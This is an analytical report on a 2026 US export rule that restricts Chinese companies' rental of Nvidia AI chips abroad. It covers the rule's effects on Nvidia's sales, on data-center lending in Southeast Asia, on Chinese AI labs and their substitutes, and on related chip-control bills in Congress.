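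Chinese renters may account for about $5 billion of Nvidia's quarterly sales. This rough estimate could be too low if King's upper limit for Chinese rentals is even roughly correct. It also includes chips in the United States, which the rule doesn't cover.

For the five countries that now need licenses, bank lending offers another check. Loans for data centers in Southeast Asia went from almost nothing to $49 billion in two years, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Nvidia's data center business takes in that much in about six weeks, and part of the $49 billion paid for buildings and electrical equipment. Companies that used their own money don't appear in the total, but many of those are American and exempt from the license requirement. The affected share of Nvidia's sales is therefore probably in single digits here too. (It overlaps with the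 share from Chinese renters, so the two shouldn't be added together.)

These are estimates of the sales subject to the rule, not of Nvidia's losses. If BIS refuses a license for 5,000 B200s in Johor, Nvidia can offer them to a buyer in Texas or Norway. It loses revenue only if it can't find another buyer or has to cut its prices. A data center operator in Johor doesn't have that option because it can't move its building.

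### What Nvidia told investors

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that. The quarter ended three weeks before the rule came out, so the forecasts are a better guide to the rule's effects than the results.

Nvidia expected revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter, give or take 3%, and assumed no sales of data center computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That assumption concerns direct sales of chips such as the H200, and does not show whether the forecast includes chips that Aolani might buy for ByteDance.

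The forecast quarter also has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, compared with revenue growth of 20% in the previous quarter. The missing H200 sales explain some of the slowdown, and Nvidia may have been cautious or unable to get enough parts. It may also have allowed for the rule, but nobody outside the company can tell.

Nvidia was more optimistic about the longer term. The day after BIS released the rule, it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which begins on February 1, 2027, from 70% to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). The timing is fairly good evidence that management expected little damage. But this is Nvidia's own forecast, made when the company had just lost its founder and badly wanted to reassure shareholders.

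Nvidia also divides its data center revenue by type of customer. The largest cloud and internet companies, or "hyperscalers", brought in $60.1 billion. The other $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, came from specialized AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Companies like Aolani and Datasection presumably belong to this second group, so the rule falls mostly on the customers whose orders were growing fastest. If the whole Chinese rental business, roughly $5 billion, belonged to this group, it would make up about a tenth of the group's purchases.

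Nvidia's full quarterly report to the SEC, the 10-Q, might have contained more detail. Nvidia normally files it on the same day as its results, but this time promised it "in the coming weeks". footnoted\*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) guessed that the company would expand its description of the risks it faces. Nvidia then missed the December 4 deadline. *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) attributes the delay partly to Huang's testimony to Congress.

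In the notice explaining the delay, Nvidia said it had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, partly because senior managers had failed to report relationships they were required to disclose. It was also checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan had complied with US rules, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). The company hasn't said how many chips are involved. If the problem turns out to be large, it could affect past revenue as well as future sales.

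### Nvidia stops shipments to four countries

Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on November 26. Partners such as Dell and Supermicro told their customers about the halt. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

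Most buyers in these countries couldn't legally have received the servers without a license anyway. The halt matters more for American companies, whose suppliers only need to file reports. If it applied to them too, Nvidia went further than the law required. That would fit with its announcement, on the day of its results, of a board committee on national security and export controls, to which its compliance staff would report directly. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, predicted that the change "may lead to self-imposed restrictions" (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*).

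Brazil wasn't among the four countries, although the rule treats it in the same way. Perhaps there were few orders to stop.

A short delay does a server maker little harm. If it has already paid for the parts of a $272 million order like Datasection's and borrows at 6%, it pays about $1.4 million in interest for each month the servers sit in a warehouse. A long delay is worse because Nvidia releases new chips every year, and a customer who has waited until the next generation is on sale will want a discount or a different product. Dell and Supermicro can avoid this if they find another buyer who wants the same configuration.

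Before the rule, Nvidia had tried a milder limit, capping its cloud partners' Chinese business at 49%, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). A partner with 10,000 B200s could have rented 4,900 of them to Tencent within that limit, nearly 15 times what the rule allows without a license. Operators that had just adjusted their business to meet Nvidia's limit may now have to adjust it again to comply with the rule.

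### Loans for data centers

In a typical loan for AI chips, a few banks promise the money and then "syndicate" the loan, selling pieces of it to other lenders so that none has too much at stake. The borrower draws the money when it buys the chips and repays it with the rent from the customer who uses them. The rule threatens this arrangement because the chips may never arrive, or the customer may have to stop renting them.

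Bloomberg reported on November 25 that four loans, worth $7.8 billion together, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. None had been canceled, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. Adding up the amounts in CFi.CN's account suggests that these are the four:

- Bridge Data Centres, $6.6 billion. Lenders postponed their checks on the borrower, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital and used to supply Megaspeed. Citi and JPMorgan had added terms on US export controls to a loan for the company, Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, reported.
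- Aolani, $480 million. Banks paused this loan, which was for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use, by November 18, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). At Datasection's price it would buy about 8,800 B200s, a quarter of the number planned for Malaysia.
- Digital Halo, $372 million. One bank dropped out.
- A data center in Thailand, $300 million. A private credit fund withdrew.

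The rule shouldn't get all the blame, because a fifth loan was in trouble more than two weeks before the rule existed. Zankore, an Indonesian AI cloud company whose backers include Nvidia and Indosat, wanted $3.1 billion for chips. Five banks underwrote the loan but couldn't sell it on to others by their target date, the end of October, according to *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026).

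Nvidia had promised that for six years it would buy up to 100 megawatts of any computing capacity Zankore couldn't sell, although the two sides hadn't finished the terms. Such a promise protects lenders if there are too few customers, but it wouldn't obviously help them if BIS refused the license and there were no chips to rent out.

Lenders increasingly want proof of a US license before they release money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Some are also considering the possibility that borrowers won't get licenses at all, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Requiring a license first protects the bank, but the borrower has to pay for land and construction while it waits and can't be sure that the chips it applied for will still be available when the license comes.

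Citi, Standard Chartered and Singapore's main banks have also started reviewing loans they have already made, CFi.CN reported. DBS, a Singaporean bank, was arranging to pay investors to take on the risk of about $1 billion of its loans, but the news slowed the deal. Existing loans may be the larger problem, because a bank can decline to fund a new project but still has to recover its money if Tencent leaves a data center that is already full of chips.

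### Operators, tenants and American cloud companies

DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, has paused its plan to list its shares in the United States. An investor group that includes Blackstone might also lower its offer for a portfolio of data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, according to the same report. Both would be early signs that investors expect less rent from Chinese tenants, though the fall in AI shares would have made this a bad time to list or sell a data center company anyway.

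Few Chinese tenants seem to have left so far. Operators that already served them have until February 17 to get a license, and neither side has much reason to end a profitable lease early. New leases are likely to change sooner. An operator may want the right to end the lease if BIS refuses a license, while the tenant won't want to pay for chips that never arrive. Either concession would reduce the guaranteed lease income that lenders can count on.

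The damage will also be uneven. Analysts at MBSB, a Malaysian bank, predicted slower licensing and customer checks for facilities that rely on Chinese AI companies or don't make clear who rents their chips. People in the industry told Mustaffa that data centers with established customers and a wider range of services might be less exposed. A site that runs ordinary servers for online shops doesn't need the chips the rule covers.

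The licensing exemption should bring American cloud companies customers in the five countries, though how many depends on whether Nvidia ships to them. These companies also rely less on the banks that have become nervous, since the largest can pay for many data centers out of their own profits.

Oracle is exempt from the license requirement for Malaysia because it is headquartered in the US, so it could win business from Malaysian competitors. But it is not exempt from the requirement for data centers with large Chinese customers, and its cluster in Johor reportedly serves ByteDance. Oracle could therefore lose ByteDance, one of the largest tenants in the region.

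## What the rule may do to Chinese AI development

A Chinese laboratory that loses its rented chips has fewer options than a data center that loses a tenant such as ByteDance, because the November rule covers data centers everywhere outside the United States and few other chips are as good. How much the rule slows Chinese AI depends on what Chinese companies can use instead and on how many licenses BIS grants for rentals.

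### What a laboratory does with its chips

An AI laboratory does small experiments to decide how to build a model, trains the model in one very large run, and then runs it for users. It has to divide its chips among these three uses.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has 30,000 H100s, half of them rented in Malaysia. It uses 20,000 for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, 5,000 for experiments and 5,000 for its chatbot. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run takes about 146 days. Without the Malaysian chips, the run would take 195 days even if the laboratory stopped its experiments and turned off the chatbot. If it kept both at the same level, it would have only 5,000 chips left for training, and the run would take about 19 months.

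The laboratory would probably cut some of each. Cutting experiments does the least immediate harm, but it makes training the next model riskier, because a flaw that a week-long trial would have exposed may not show up until months into the main run. Cutting back the chatbot would lose the laboratory users and revenue.

Serving foreign users is the work Chinese laboratories can most easily leave to other companies. They publish the weights of many of their models, so a cloud company in Singapore can run one for its own customers. The rule probably doesn't cover this if the laboratory gets none of the computing power. Foreign users can then keep using the model, but the cloud company keeps most of the money.

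### Moonshot and Z.AI

The most specific evidence about individual companies comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a November 26 Reuters report carried by The Business Times. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers, and that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

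If every release takes the same amount of computing, a gap twice as long means Moonshot expects to lose at least half its computing power. But the forecast assumes a complete cutoff, which the rule doesn't require. Moonshot's existing providers have until February 17 to get licenses, and rentals below the threshold remain legal.

Z.AI, another Chinese laboratory, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it is already late. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The rule can't have caused much of this delay, because it had been in force for only a week and existing data centers could still serve their Chinese customers. The same source said Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, and that the rule could push the release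 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds DeepSeek to the companies whose flagship models are stalling. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind competitors, but attributes the possible lag to several pressures, including the crackdown on distillation.

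OpenAI and Anthropic were making distillation harder at about the same time as Washington restricted chip rentals. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the two as a combined threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell how much of that the rule caused.

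The largest companies probably have more options. Tencent and Alibaba have US approval to buy large numbers of chips, though few have reached them in mainland China, and ByteDance can keep renting chips for TikTok's recommendations. A startup such as Moonshot could rent from one of these companies inside China, but it would be competing with that company for scarce chips.

### What could replace the rented chips

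Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If the rentals disappeared and everything else went as forecast, the total would be 6 million, about a third lower. The companies' supply from other sources was growing by 2.4 million a year, so they would reach 8.8 million about 14 months later than forecast. The real delay should be shorter, because BIS will probably license some rentals and miss others.

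Chinese companies could replace the rented chips most quickly with American chips they have already bought. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would replace more than half of the approximately 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rented in 2026, and they are good enough for both training models and serving users. Installing them would take months because they would need about 0.8 gigawatts of power.

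The Chinese government has let few of these chips into the mainland. That policy hurt Chinese companies less when they could rent Blackwells in Malaysia. If the 600,000 figure is right, China could undo much of the rule's early effect by issuing import licenses.

New purchases are a less reliable source because Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written before the rule, warned that H200 sales would give China high-end chips it couldn't otherwise get and help it build better frontier models. It also called cloud rental "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the ban on buying chips.

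Chinese chips are the most important substitute in the long run, but they are slower to arrive. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese manufacturers had supplied slightly less computing power in total than Chinese companies were renting. In Huawei's September 2025 roadmap, the Ascend 950 chips for 2026 perform about one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, half the speed of an H100, so replacing the rentals would take about two million of them. The Ascend 960, planned for the end of 2027, would be twice as fast as the 950 and roughly match the H100, a chip from 2022.

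A laboratory also has to rewrite software made for Nvidia's chips and keep thousands of unfamiliar chips working together for months. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model. Huawei has had more than a year to improve since then. Still, Chinese chips seem likely to take over running models for users first and the largest training runs last.

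Chinese laboratories may instead train models at home and run the finished ones overseas, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the chip research firm of that name. This would make sense if they kept their best Nvidia chips in China for training and used small rented sites abroad to serve their users.

Those small sites are legal as long as a Chinese customer stays under the threshold, which allows at most about 333 B200s. That is enough for a modest chatbot service and for many experiments, which don't have to run in the same place. It can't replace the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance wanted in Malaysia.

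Even small rentals may be hard to find. Stan (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers of Nvidia chips have told "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, that they won't supply any neocloud that rents capacity to Chinese companies. Refusing all such rentals is safer for the sellers than adding up each customer's TPP, but it also cuts off small Chinese companies whose rentals fall below the rule's threshold.

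Chinese laboratories can also try to reduce the number of chips they need. On November 23 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion, roughly three to four times as many. If that holds up across different tasks, the design could save a lot of computing power in both training and use. But laboratories find such improvements by running experiments, which also require chips, and American laboratories can copy a good design. Greater efficiency therefore helps Chinese models keep improving more than it helps them catch up with American ones.

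Distillation also saves computing power. A laboratory puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which spares it some of the trial and error of finding good answers. Distillation helps mostly after the main training run, and it works less well the more closely the stronger model's owner watches for it. Z.AI's delay suggests that distillation is becoming a weaker substitute for computing power just as Chinese companies need it more.

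Smuggling is a large, illegal substitute for renting chips abroad. According to SemiAnalysis data in the article by Nanos and colleagues, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of the server, that would be more than 1.1 million H100s. The Institute for Progress's 22% share for smuggled chips gives a similar figure, about 1 million H100-equivalents. Restricting rentals makes smuggling more profitable, though the new license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand make it harder.

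### Does the rule end a contradiction?

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* sets out the simplest argument for the rule, which is that it made no sense to ban buying a chip but allow renting it, because the resulting model was the same either way. Representative John Moolenaar supported the rule on these grounds.

One reply is that renting is different because the provider can cut off a customer. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds examine a policy based on this idea. Chinese companies would keep renting American computing power, but only through the largest American cloud companies, which would be easier to supervise than Aolani or Megaspeed. But customers would keep the weights of any model they had finished training, even if they later lost access to the chips. The threat of a cutoff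 also has little value if the US government is unwilling to carry it out.

The rule hasn't entirely removed the contradiction, because its review policy is more lenient toward rentals of Blackwell chips than toward sales, and Chinese companies can still rent chips in Virginia.

### Would it help Huawei?

Jensen Huang and others in the technology industry argue that tighter controls speed up China's progress toward making its own chips and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American ones. Goujon and Reynolds contrast this view with that of Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls.

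The second camp is worried about "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. Laboratories already use AI to write code and optimize their chips, but a model that could build its successor without human help might give whoever had it first a decisive lead. On this view, the United States has a short period in which its advantage in computing power matters most. Anthropic also wants limits on the speed of frontier development, and the argument is that America can afford to slow down only if China slows down too. (Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia would like to sell chips to Chinese companies and Anthropic competes with them.)

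Goujon and Reynolds estimated the ratio of the United States' computing power to that of Chinese companies under two policies. Their estimates for 2030 depend on how well China expands its own chip production.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals continue through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
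| Strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, and a rollback of H200 licenses | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict policy includes much more than the November rule. Without that policy, Goujon and Reynolds estimate a 6-fold gap in computing power in 2027. If the November rule ended all rentals and nothing else changed, the institute's forecast implies that China would have about a third less computing power by the end of that year, which would widen a 6-fold gap to about 9-fold. A 12-fold gap would probably also require less smuggling and fewer H200s.

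The table can also be used to test Huang's argument. If he is completely right, strict controls cause China to succeed at making chips, and looser ones would have kept its production weak. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but the strict policy would give the United States a larger lead until then. By this measure, the controls don't backfire before 2030.

They could backfire later, because a China with a strong chip industry might catch up faster in the 2030s and sell its chips to other countries. The measure also leaves out Nvidia's lost revenue and whatever influence Washington gets from Chinese dependence. But China was already trying to replace American chips, as its treatment of the H200 shows. Its chipmakers couldn't meet demand at home before the rule, so extra orders won't help them much until they can make more chips.

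### Did it come too late?

Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models on chips abroad, and the rule can't take back what they learned from that work.

The rule came before most of the growth in rentals that the Institute for Progress expected, including a near tripling in 2027. If recursive self-improvement is close, 2027 is also an important year for widening the gap. If AI advances more gradually, the 2030 figures matter more, and those depend heavily on factories in China that the rule doesn't directly affect.

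### Do the gaps matter?

The threshold, the exception for recommender systems and the shortage of inspectors make the rule easier to evade. But so far companies have been more cautious than it requires. Nvidia announced on November 30 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nanos and colleagues describe suppliers and investors as "putting the brakes on anything related to China".

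SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If all of it were three-year leases on Datasection's terms for Osaka, it would cover about 155,000 B200s, or nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents. That would be more than a fifth of the growth in rentals that the institute expected for 2027. Some of the customers may not be Chinese, and some of the delayed deals may still go ahead.

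Chips that Chinese companies stop renting can be rented to American companies instead. Each chip that moves this way widens the gap in computing power, since Chinese companies lose capacity and American companies gain it. The Business Times reported that data centers in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Falling AI shares may have contributed to that drop as much as the rule did.

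This caution may not last. Sellers are turning away Chinese business while Congress is questioning Huang and nobody knows how BIS will use its powers. If BIS punishes none of the operators that continue without a license after February 17, some of these sellers will decide the risk is worth taking.

### The chip controls in the defense bill

In early December Congress was preparing to add three export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach measures that might not pass alone. Beijing had already denounced the idea of adding these three in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

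Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed before going into the defense package, which Congress had not yet released. That day Huang testified to the committee and acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

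The AI Overwatch Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. BIS already presumes that it will refuse Blackwell licenses, so the ban would mainly stop the president from changing that policy. Even this might not matter much, because an 18-month ban that began around the new year would end in mid-2028, and Trump has talked about allowing Blackwell sales "in two or three years", which would be late 2028 at the earliest. The power to block H200 licenses could make more difference to China's supply.

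The act also contains language on remote access, backed by Senator David McCormick, who, as Wise notes, sponsors the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act with Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons. If the defense bill includes the same power to regulate remote use, it would fix two weaknesses in the rule. BIS could restrict Chinese companies' rentals inside the United States, and it would no longer have to argue that an operator "transfers" chips that never move. BIS would still have to write the new restrictions, so the loophole for rentals inside the United States would not close as soon as the bill became law.

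The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". These measures would help with smuggling but do little about rentals, because a chip in Johor is in the same place whether a Malaysian bank or Tencent is using it.

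The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML, a Dutch company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one, and give US allies 150 days to align their own controls with it. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so ASML could still maintain restricted machines in China with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, which gives the Dutch government a reason to resist.

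Of the three, the MATCH Act would do the most to address the objection that restricting rentals helps Huawei. Goujon and Reynolds estimate that, under strict controls, the American lead in 2030 would be 17-fold if Chinese chip production is weak and 5-fold if it is strong. The act would work slowly because China's factories could keep using the machines they have. Those machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so the effect would depend on how often the United States permitted servicing.

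Some conservatives want none of this in the bill. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to keep a similar measure out of the defense bill. Its position is weaker this time because it has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, which makes it harder to argue that a ban on Blackwell sales there would cost it much in the near future.
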